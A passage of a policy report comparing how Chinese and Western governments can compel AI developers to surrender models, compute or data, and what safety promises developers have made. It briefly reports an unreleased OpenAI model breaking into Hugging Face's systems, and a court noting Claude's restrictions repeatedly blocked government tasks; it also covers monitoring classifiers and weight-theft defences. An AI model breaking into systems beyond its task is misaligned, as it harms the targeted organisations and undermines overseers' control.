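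A separate rule on exit bans, article 4 of State Council Decree 841, is public. According to CMS's *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime* (2026), a law firm's analysis, it lets the commerce ministry and other authorities restrict a Chinese citizen's departure if the person has broken export control or technology trade rules and the breach may endanger industrial or technological security. AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) described the rule more broadly in September, as covering people whom the authorities consider a danger to that security. An engineer who had broken none of these rules wouldn't fall under article 4, although the approval system that Bloomberg describes could still apply.

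In practice, the two measures keep the people who understand the models inside China, where officials can reach them, though neither obliges anyone to work for the PLA. An engineer who wants permission to attend a conference abroad also has a reason to stay on good terms with the office that grants it.

### The October 2026 export controls

On 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports. The ministries were still inviting comments until 15 November, so the title of Chan's *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (2026) is premature. However, exporters had to start registering certain technology transfers immediately (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026).

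The draft export controls would ban the export of core technology for large models trained on "national key sensitive data", and of AI agents that serve national defence, key information infrastructure or core government affairs, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). A researcher interviewed by the newspaper said that large models that are less sensitive but still "important" would be in the restricted category.

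The draft's controls would mainly cover the transfer of technology itself, including putting a restricted model on servers abroad. They would not cover access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, or technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. A developer that wanted to move its only copy of a closed model out of the Chinese authorities' reach might need a licence, or the law might prohibit the move.

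Export controls limit where a company can send a model, but they do not give the PLA a copy, and the company can still refuse to share the model at home. The controls may even make some developers more reluctant to work for the military, because a company that adapts an agent for national defence risks being unable to sell that agent abroad.

The government has also tried to influence releases directly. Reuters reported in July that officials had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI (Zhipu's name abroad) restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. This is better evidence of pressure on frontier developers than anything known about their Party committees, because it concerns specific companies and their best models. But Reuters didn't report any request for the companies to hand over a model.

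### Refusals and forced transfers

The clearest case of Chinese technology companies resisting a demand for data involved lending. In 2018, the central bank licensed Baihang Credit to pool information on borrowers, with affiliates of Alibaba and Tencent as shareholders. The Financial Times reported in 2019 that both groups were refusing to give Baihang their customers' loan data. Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, changed course after regulators halted its share sale in November 2020 and forced it to restructure. In September 2021, Ant's consumer-credit service said it would supply data to the central bank's own credit database.

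Large companies could therefore withhold commercially valuable data from a civilian authority for years, until the state was willing to threaten the whole business. The case is only a rough guide to what an AI developer could do, because the central bank wanted continuing access to records on many millions of borrowers, whereas a military unit that wanted a model would need the company's cooperation for much less time.

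Cheng and Lim find that contracts and regulations tightly control what Chinese AI companies may do with government data, and that many companies prefer synthetic, public or proprietary datasets. This weakens the common argument that companies benefit from state contracts because they can train on government data, and the broader view that the state and industry share everything they have. But the finding concerns data that the state gives to companies, so it is only weak evidence about whether a company can refuse to give data to the state.

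There is no comparable public case of an AI developer turning down the PLA. The drone maker DJI comes closest. It has said since 2022 that it doesn't sell its products for military use, and it requires its distributors not to sell to customers who clearly plan such use. McFaul and Bresnick still found PLA procurement documents for DJI drones. A PLA unit can look for a reseller, just as it can have a contractor download DeepSeek, so a developer's refusal may hinder the military very little.

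There is also no documented case of the authorities forcing an AI developer to transfer weights, computing hardware or a training dataset. They have, however, obtained user records from technology companies. In 2005, a Chinese court sentenced the journalist Shi Tao to ten years in prison, partly on the basis of account information that Yahoo had given investigators. Yahoo said it had to follow local law. The public learned about the transfer because the court cited the information in its verdict, but no such verdict would follow if a military unit took a model for its own use.

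Developers also have little reason to discuss their dealings with the PLA. Those that refuse to work with it may not want to publicize that in China, and those that agree may lose business abroad. Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026) reports that the US Department of Defense added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of Chinese military companies in June 2026. In 2025, Reuters asked DeepSeek and Alibaba about military use of their models, and neither replied.

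### Compulsion, purchase or cooperation?

In most documented cases, the People's Liberation Army (PLA) buys civilian AI. Its units advertise what they need, companies and universities compete for the contract, and the PLA pays the winner. There is almost no evidence that it gets chips or computing time any other way.

Many suppliers cooperate willingly, seeking military work and profiting from it. It is less clear whether the frontier developers do. Their models appear in PLA projects, but the companies that bid to install them are often unrelated firms like 100 Trust. The visits to Zhipu are the best evidence of a closer relationship with a leading developer, but they are consistent with a sale, voluntary help or an order.

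Compulsion is the least documented explanation. Kania's prediction that coercion wouldn't become a systematic way for the military to obtain technology has held up well so far. But the record is a weak test of that prediction for frontier models, because Chinese developers have published so many of their best models that the PLA has rarely needed to ask for one. If Beijing persuades them to keep their most capable models closed, the PLA will be unable to download those models and will have to negotiate with the developer or use one of the state's powers to demand access. Developers that have so far been able to ignore the military's interest in their models will then have to respond to it.

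## What safety promises have Western and Chinese developers made?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a detailed safety framework, with tests for dangerous capabilities and safeguards for models that have them. Chinese developers have mostly signed shorter pledges that set no thresholds. Nearly all these promises are voluntary, and the companies can rewrite them. Neither the three Western frameworks nor the Chinese pledges commit developers to refuse their own government's demand for model weights, or to disclose such a demand.

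### Which capabilities trigger safeguards

A capability threshold describes an ability that would make a model much more dangerous. The developer tests each new model against its thresholds and adds safeguards if the model reaches one.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it can automate complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks that use them. OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before it releases a High model to the public, and must have safeguards for a Critical model even during development.

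Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also covers nuclear and radiological weapons and large-scale manipulation. Its thresholds are vaguer. For example, a model reaches the cyberattack threshold when it gives attackers enough help to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Before an external release, staff must write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. For weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, Google requires a safety case only for external release, so it could use a model that reaches these thresholds internally without one.

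The 8 July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that could sabotage the work people rely on them for, and one concerns automated research. A model would cross the automated research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI had probably doubled the pace of AI progress. The policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks.

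The Nanjing developer from the earlier examples is withholding a model that could help an amateur carry out serious cyberattacks. OpenAI would probably class that model as High, which would require it to add safeguards before release. Google would have to decide whether the likely harm was "severe". Anthropic's policy has no specific rule for this case, but the company could still withhold the model.

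### Promises to pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic still described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

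The February 2026 rewrite ended that general commitment. Anthropic argues that if one developer stopped while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It now separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and doesn't promise to follow those recommendations if other developers don't.

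Anthropic still makes two promises to delay, and both depend on its competitors. The first applies if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the automated research threshold, and has clear evidence that nobody else is close. It will then delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. Under the second, if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until it contains the risk at least as well. Neither promise would apply if a close competitor, in China or anywhere else, published little about its safeguards. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in that case, but it has not promised to.

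In return, Anthropic now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. An outside reviewer must examine the report if it covers a model past the automated research threshold and the public version omits important information. The reports give outsiders more to criticise than a promise alone did, but the reviewer can't stop a release.

OpenAI loosened its framework in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, but would now consider releasing a high-risk model with safeguards, or even a critical-risk one if a rival had already released something similar. The framework's wording is stricter than this summary, allowing OpenAI to lower its safeguards only after rigorously confirming that a rival has released such a system without comparable protection. OpenAI must also announce the change, judge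 that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival.

In the same document, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" if a model reaches the Critical level, until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

That promise faced its first test in August 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. Another unreleased OpenAI model had already broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that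 rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was Critical, the first to receive that rating, and that OpenAI considered the safeguards good enough for release.

OpenAI kept at least part of its promise. It delayed a valuable model and accepted monitoring that used about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored. But some training and testing continued throughout, and OpenAI decided for itself what a Critical standard required. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI expected to update the document before any model reached that level, but it was still rewriting it in August. The two-week pause also followed the Hugging Face break-in, so it is hard to tell how much of the slowdown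 the threshold caused. Still, this is the best available evidence that a leading developer will make a real sacrifice to slow down when its own tests alarm it.

OpenAI went further in late September with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which says developers should have to document safety before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. At the time, OpenAI was still working on a framework to make this a rule.

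Google DeepMind has made no comparable promise to halt. It will go ahead if it judges the remaining risk acceptable, and may consider whether other companies' public models are just as capable and less protected. It has still held models back. On 30 September Google withheld Gemini 4 Argon, then its most powerful model, from the general public, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

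### Who decides

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone they name, makes the final decision and can act without the group. A committee of the board can review that decision, and the full board can reverse it. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which does the testing, in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists.

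Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. If their case depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it. The trust, a separate body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, has also been able to order an outside review since April 2026.

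Google DeepMind leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function" and doesn't name the people in it. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the April update, welcomes the new lower-level warning thresholds and stronger security standard but calls the governance section thin. The criticism is fair, because an outsider can't tell from the framework whom to hold responsible for a bad decision.

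### Access controls in layers

The innermost layer of access control limits which employees can reach the model weights. In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) described plans to end employees' permanent access. An employee would need a stated reason, a colleague's approval and a physical security key, and would then get temporary access with the fewest permissions possible. Researchers would work through tools that don't expose the weights, and fake weights would serve as bait for intruders. The plans were non-binding, although Anthropic noted that many of the security measures were already in place.

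OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, lists encryption, approval by more than one person and detailed logs of access to the weights. Google relies on background checks and access restrictions, which it considers enough for now to deal with staff who might misuse a model.

The next layer controls who outside the company can use the model, and with which safeguards. Most customers never receive the weights. They send requests to the developer's servers, where smaller AI systems called classifiers screen requests and answers and can block dangerous ones. Developers may give vetted users broader access. OpenAI first opened Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Anthropic exempts some trusted users from its classifiers. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety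 & Security Report* (2026) describes a trusted-access scheme called Fairwind.

A developer can spot suspicious requests, close accounts and quickly tighten filters only while the model runs on servers that the developer controls. Anyone else who has the weights can run the model without these checks.

Developers' usage policies are contract terms that forbid customers to use a model for certain purposes, such as making weapons or running covert political campaigns. The developer can suspend or sue a customer who breaks them. The terms bind only those who agree to them, but that can include a government that buys access like any other customer. This is how Anthropic came into dispute with the US Defense Department in 2026 over military uses of its models.

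### How well developers guard weights against hostile states

Developers describe the security of model weights on a scale from RAND, an American research institute. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) introduced the scale, which has five levels, each defined by the kind of attacker a company could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers the company could probably stop | Where developers recommend it |
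|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | – |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Google recommends an extended version, "2+", for models past its weapons, cyber or manipulation thresholds |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Google, for models that have greatly accelerated AI development |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies | Google, for fully automated AI research; Anthropic, for the whole industry, for automated research and novel weapons |
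| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | – |

None of the three companies claims in its framework that it could reliably keep a determined state out today. Google DeepMind accepts that a model good at cyberattacks "might be of interest to well-resourced state actors", but recommends only level 2+ security for it, because it thinks stronger security would slow innovation too much and defenders could adapt to a theft. It also follows RAND's general goals for each level, so a Google model at level 3 need not meet every specific measure RAND lists.

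Anthropic promises to keep at least the protections it calls ASL-3, but in May 2025 it narrowed what they must achieve. The security standard already excluded attacks by highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the change extended that exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons risk came mainly from large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal the weights added little to it. That makes sense if the threat is an amateur trying to build a weapon, but less sense if it is a government that wants the model for its own programmes, because one stolen copy would be enough. Anthropic recommends level 4 for that kind of threat, but as an industry-wide standard that it can't guarantee to meet alone. It has also started experimental research into defences against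 the best-resourced attackers.

OpenAI lists ordinary security practices instead of using RAND's levels. These include restricted permissions, continuous monitoring and outside audits, and OpenAI intends them to stop both outsiders and insiders. Readers can check whether OpenAI has these controls more easily than they can judge which attackers they would stop.

The RAND scale rates a company's defences against theft and does not cover valid legal orders to hand over the file.

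### What Chinese developers have signed

Zhipu was the only company from mainland China among the 16 that first signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. Two other Chinese developers, 01.AI and MiniMax, joined later. The signatories agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, and to define when a model's risks would become intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that point. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot did not sign.

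Zhipu seems to have missed the deadline. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by an American organisation that tests AI models, covers the published policies of twelve companies, none of them Chinese. Some of the Western signatories, such as Mistral and IBM, aren't on the list either.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed a domestic pledge drawn up by the AI Industry Alliance of China, which has close links to a research academy under the industry ministry. They agreed to set up safety teams, test models with simulated attacks before release, protect their data and infrastructure, explain what their models can and can't do, and support research on frontier AI safety.

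Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, argued in early 2025 that this pledge showed Chinese and Western companies were converging. They have converged on testing and internal organisation, but the Chinese signatories set no threshold for adding stronger safeguards and did not promise to stop. An outsider could check whether DeepSeek had a safety team, but couldn't use the pledge to show that it should have withheld a particular model.

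The closest Chinese equivalent to the Western frameworks is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, published in July 2025 by Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-supported research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy. It covers cyberattacks, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of human control over AI. If a model crosses a "yellow line", which serves as an early warning, the developer should release it only with stronger safeguards and tighter control. If it crosses a "red line", the developer should suspend deployment or development.

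Researchers at the laboratory also tested Chinese and foreign models against these thresholds and found that none had crossed a red line. Those tests are well over a year old and reveal little about current models. The framework shows that Chinese researchers have worked out how thresholds could work, but it doesn't oblige DeepSeek or Alibaba to adopt them.

The commercial developers' own publications are narrower. In a *Nature* paper in September 2025, DeepSeek rated the safety of its R1 model as moderate without separate filters, about the same as an older OpenAI model, and better with DeepSeek's own filtering system. The same month, Alibaba released Qwen3Guard, a set of free models that screen requests and answers for harmful content. Both help companies run chatbots responsibly, but neither commits its developer to hold back a dangerous model.

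Open release also removes most layers of access control, so any protection has to be in the model itself. Zhipu published GLM-4.5 in 2025 under the permissive MIT licence, which DeepSeek also used for R1. Moonshot's 2025 licence for Kimi K2 added little beyond a requirement that very large commercial users display the model's name.

### Moonshot's removal of cyberattack data

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. To limit misuse, the company removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data, according to a report that month in The Next Web, a technology news site. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 per cent to 81 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for its predecessor.

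The approach suits an open-weight model because every copy of the weights has the same weaker ability. A user can delete a filter in minutes, but has to retrain the model to teach it what it never learned. Someone with suitable data and enough computing power could probably do so.

The effect was also small. The removal lowered the model's score by 9.5 percentage points, while other improvements had left it 48 points above its predecessor. Any good programming assistant must be able to find flaws in ordinary software, so it has already learned much of what an attacker needs. Moonshot still deserves some credit for accepting a lower score on a test that companies like to advertise. But the decision covered only one model, and the company can put the material back in the next one.

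### Who can enforce these promises

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) turned some of the voluntary practices into law. Since January 2026 it has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must cover the security of unreleased model weights. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state and avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A developer can weaken its framework, but must publish the change and its reasons for it within 30 days.

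SB 53's effect depends on which document a company designates under it. OpenAI designated its Frontier Governance Framework and keeps its Preparedness Framework separate, partly to cover practices that go beyond the legal minimum. Both documents define their top level for cyberattacks in nearly the same way. But OpenAI promises to halt development at that level only in the Preparedness Framework, so California would find that promise harder to enforce. Anthropic also has a separate document for complying with SB 53. As a result, no regulator can directly enforce most of the companies' strongest promises.

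The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and protect the models from theft. Developers can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary code of practice, from July 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, but no Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories. Companies that don't sign, including Chinese ones, must still obey the Act if they offer such models in the EU. The European Commission has been able to fine offenders since August 2026. An Irish subsidiary is responsible for OpenAI's compliance.

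Under the code, companies must state which attackers their security is meant to stop. The list must include insiders, criminals and other outsiders without state backing. The code doesn't set a RAND security level or expressly require every signatory to withstand attacks by a hostile state.

| Promise | Legal status | Who can enforce it | Demands from the developer's own government |
|---|---|---|---|
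| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks | Voluntary, except where a legally required document repeats them | Mainly the company's own leaders and board | No promise to refuse or disclose them |
| Usage terms and trusted-access agreements | Contract | The developer, by ending access or suing | Bind a government only as a customer |
| SB 53 framework | Required by law | California's attorney general | Lawful federal activity isn't a "catastrophic risk" under the law |
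| EU code of practice | Voluntary way to meet legal duties | European Commission, through the AI Act | The Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes |
| Seoul commitments | Voluntary | Nobody | Companies may involve home governments in setting thresholds |
| Chinese industry pledge | Voluntary | No legal enforcement | Not covered |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI framework | Voluntary guidance | Only a developer that adopts it | Not covered |
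| Moonshot's data removal | A decision about one model | Nobody | Not covered |

China's binding AI rules don't require developers to assess the dangers that the Western frameworks focus on most, because the filing process for public chatbots deals mostly with content.

When Western frameworks mention governments, it is mostly as partners in safety. Google DeepMind aims to tell the appropriate authorities if a model poses a serious risk that it hasn't dealt with, and may share test results and plans for reducing the danger, but it doesn't offer them the weights. Anthropic allows for national security restrictions on what it can publish in its risk reports. It has promised to say when it has removed something from a public report and to try to explain why, though the explanation may have to be very general. If a secret government order affected a model's safety, readers might learn only that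 something had been removed.

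## What can Western governments compel their own developers to hand over?

The US government can make an AI developer or cloud provider serve the military ahead of other customers and report how it trains and protects its models. The law is unsettled on whether the government can also demand a copy of the weights, because no federal statute expressly covers such a demand and no court has ruled on one. The European Union can examine a model for safety, and Britain can secretly order communications companies to help its intelligence services. In February 2026 the US Defense Department threatened to compel Anthropic to supply its Claude models without restrictions. The department blacklisted the company instead, and the two are still in court.

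### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, lets the US president direct private industry for national defence. The president can use it without a war or a declared emergency, whereas most of China's powers to requisition property begin only after mobilisation. The Act was due to expire in December 2026 unless Congress renewed it again, as Phillips reported in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (2026).

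Title I of the Act contains the powers to compel. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, writes that officials regularly use it to place priority orders, including for software, and that a company must fill these orders before any others. The president can also make a company accept a contract it is able to perform, and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks necessary. Presidents have used these broader powers far less often, for example to ration metals during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic.

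Compute is the easiest asset for a government to obtain. Nobody seriously disputes that the Act allows a priority order putting a military job at the front of a cloud provider's queue. The Act's wording probably also allows the government to allocate a share of a private training cluster to the army for months, but no court has considered this.

The Act's definition of "materials" helps the government demand weights, because it includes products and technical information connected with their use. That is wider than the "other materials" in China's April draft. But most frontier developers sell access to their closed models and keep the files, and Commerce Department rules let a company reject a priority order for something it doesn't supply, unless the department directs otherwise. Some agencies think they can force companies to make products they don't ordinarily make. James Baker, a former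 chief judge of the US military's highest court, argues that Congress would have had to grant that power clearly.

Suppose the Nanjing developer from the earlier examples were in Texas. Because it hasn't released its dangerous model to anyone, it could argue that the model isn't a product it supplies. It had no such defence in Nanjing, and no American court has tested the argument. The defence would weaken once the company gave a few vetted customers access, because the government could then say that it wanted an existing product on different terms. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation clause arguably favours the government in that kind of case.

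An order to retrain the model without its safeguards would be harder to defend. It looks like a demand for a new product, and it might violate the company's freedom of speech if courts treat training decisions as expression. Rozenshtein compares it with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one of those requests. But the FBI relied on a general statute about court orders, whereas the Defense Production Act expressly grants a power to compel.

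Title VII of the Defense Production Act lets the government require reports, inspect records and property, and take sworn testimony. President Biden used it in October 2023 to make developers report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They had to describe the training, give the results of safety tests, and say who held the weights and how they were protected. They did not have to hand over the weights themselves. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the location and computing power of each cluster.

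President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished a rule to require regular reports. The Act remained in force, so a president could bring the reports back without asking Congress. A president might also use Title VII to inspect a training dataset. Title VII would be a poor basis for taking a model for the military to run, since the inspection power exists to help officials administer the Act.

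Wilfully disobeying a Title I order is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison and a fine of up to $10,000. Rozenshtein expects a developer to comply under protest and ask a court to suspend the order, which a judge can do within days. The government pays for what it orders, and the Act protects the company if other customers sue over delays.

Trump has said that existing laws already let the government rein in dangerous AI, but experts warned Phillips that nobody had tested these laws on frontier models. Others think presidents already stretch the Defense Production Act too far. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, argues that administrations of both parties have turned it into a general tool of economic intervention by expanding what counts as national defence.

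### Surveillance and data orders

American surveillance laws let the government obtain what people say to a model much more easily than the model itself. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American service providers. A special court reviews the programme's rules each year but doesn't approve individual targets. The government then sends a provider a secret directive, and the provider must give whatever help the collection requires.

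In April 2024 Congress extended the duty to other companies with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, reportedly to cover data centres. That version of the law was set to expire after two years unless renewed, but surveillance the court has already approved can continue for up to a year after that.

A chatbot company could therefore receive a directive for a foreign user's conversations. No published ruling settles whether messages between a person and a chatbot count as communications under the Act, but the company would be unwise to rely on that uncertainty. A directive couldn't be used to obtain model weights, because they aren't anyone's communications. The duty to assist also covers only the collection itself, so a directive couldn't oblige engineers to adapt a model for intelligence analysts. Article 14 of China's intelligence law has no such limit. A provider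 can challenge a directive in the special court. Yahoo challenged one under an earlier version of the US law and lost in 2008, after the government threatened fines of $250,000 a day. The public didn't learn that Yahoo was the company involved until years later.

National security letters are narrower. The FBI can use one without a judge's approval to get a customer's name, address, length of service and billing records from a communications provider. It can't use one to get the content of conversations, model weights or training data. The letters usually bar the company from disclosing that it received one, but the company can contest the ban in court.

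The CLOUD Act of 2018 settled that a provider under US jurisdiction must produce communications and customer records that it controls, even if the server is in another country. The Act created no new grounds for demanding data, and police still need a warrant to read a customer's files. Those files can include an AI model. If a start-up keeps its model's weights on Amazon's servers and a judge finds probable cause that they are evidence of a crime, Amazon may have to produce them, even if the servers are in Ireland.

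The broad version of Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress let expire in March 2020, was the US law best suited to obtaining model weights. It let the FBI ask the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court for "any tangible things" relevant to certain national security investigations. Its breadth became a scandal in 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed that the government had used it to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk.

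### Emergency powers and the taking of property

An American president can't seize a company's property just by declaring an emergency. In 1952 President Truman took over steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress or the Constitution and had it from neither. The title of the Defense Production Act that let the president requisition property lapsed in 1953, when Congress chose not to renew it. The main emergency statute today, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, covers property in which foreigners have an interest, so it is of little use against an American developer.

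Under the Selective Service Act of 1948, the US president can still place a compulsory order for "articles or materials" that Congress has authorised for the armed forces, and can take over the plant of a company that refuses. Lawmakers had factories in mind. A data centre might count as a "facility", but model weights are about as awkward a fit for "articles" as they are for the Chinese wording.

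If the US government takes property, the Fifth Amendment requires just compensation, which normally means market value. The Supreme Court ruled in a 1984 case about Monsanto's pesticide data that trade secrets can be property for this purpose. A developer could argue that a copied model had lost much of its value because the company no longer controlled who had it, but no American court has put a price on a copied model. The same argument is much harder to make under China's draft mobilisation law, which covers only "direct economic losses".

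### The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for defence work were looser than its commercial ones and allowed offensive cyber operations, but they ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contractual, because Anthropic couldn't see the department's prompts and couldn't alter or switch off a model that the department had installed.

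During talks in autumn 2025 about putting Claude on a new military platform, the Defense Department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told officials that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law hadn't anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. He offered to help the department move to another supplier. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all the department's AI contracts include "any lawful use" language.

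On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If Anthropic refused, he would cut it off from the department and its partners by designating it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make the company provide Claude without the restrictions. The second threat implied that the department needed Claude, which contradicted the first threat's premise that Claude was too dangerous to use. Senator Elizabeth Warren said Congress hadn't passed the Act to let officials "extort American companies", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026).

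Amodei published his refusal on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the department what it wanted. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Defense Department and some others six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help with the transition. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to Fortune's *Judge* (2026).

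Hegseth didn't carry out the threat to use the Defense Production Act. Anthropic received the formal designations on 4 March. As Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, the department had issued them under two separate statutes, which is why two courts became involved. Emil Michael, the under secretary, had just described Anthropic as "hostile" in the memo supporting one of the designations. On 4 March he also emailed Amodei a draft contract and said they were "very close".

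### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in California and Washington on 9 March. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in California suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's boycott and the first designation. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the second designation. Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, quotes the judges as weighing "financial harm to a single private company" against interference with how the military gets AI during an active conflict.

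Lin gave her final judgment on 27 August, and Anthropic won on nearly every claim. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the statute didn't apply, because it concerns sabotage by an adversary, and that nothing in it allowed Hegseth to order every defence contractor to boycott the company. By then the government had largely abandoned its argument that Anthropic could tamper with a model in use, and warned instead that a future version might arrive "poisoned". Lin left the department free to choose another supplier.

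On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled the other way, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). He noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. He also found that the department had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over Anthropic's views on AI regulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented on whether Anthropic met the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk.

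The statutes differ, but the judges also disagreed about why the government acted. Lin's explanation fits Michael's email better, since officials don't usually seek a new contract with a suspected saboteur. The Washington majority's explanation fits the timing better, since Amodei had argued publicly for AI safety for years and the department moved against him only when he refused its terms. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the government by arguing instead that a military can't make plans that depend on a crucial supplier who reserves control over lawful uses. That is a good reason to change suppliers, but a much weaker reason to forbid a caterer with an army contract to buy a Claude subscription.

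On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November. Unless the full court intervenes, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them. Lin ruled against the wider boycott and against the ban at most of the civilian agencies she considered.

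### What refusal cost, and what it achieved

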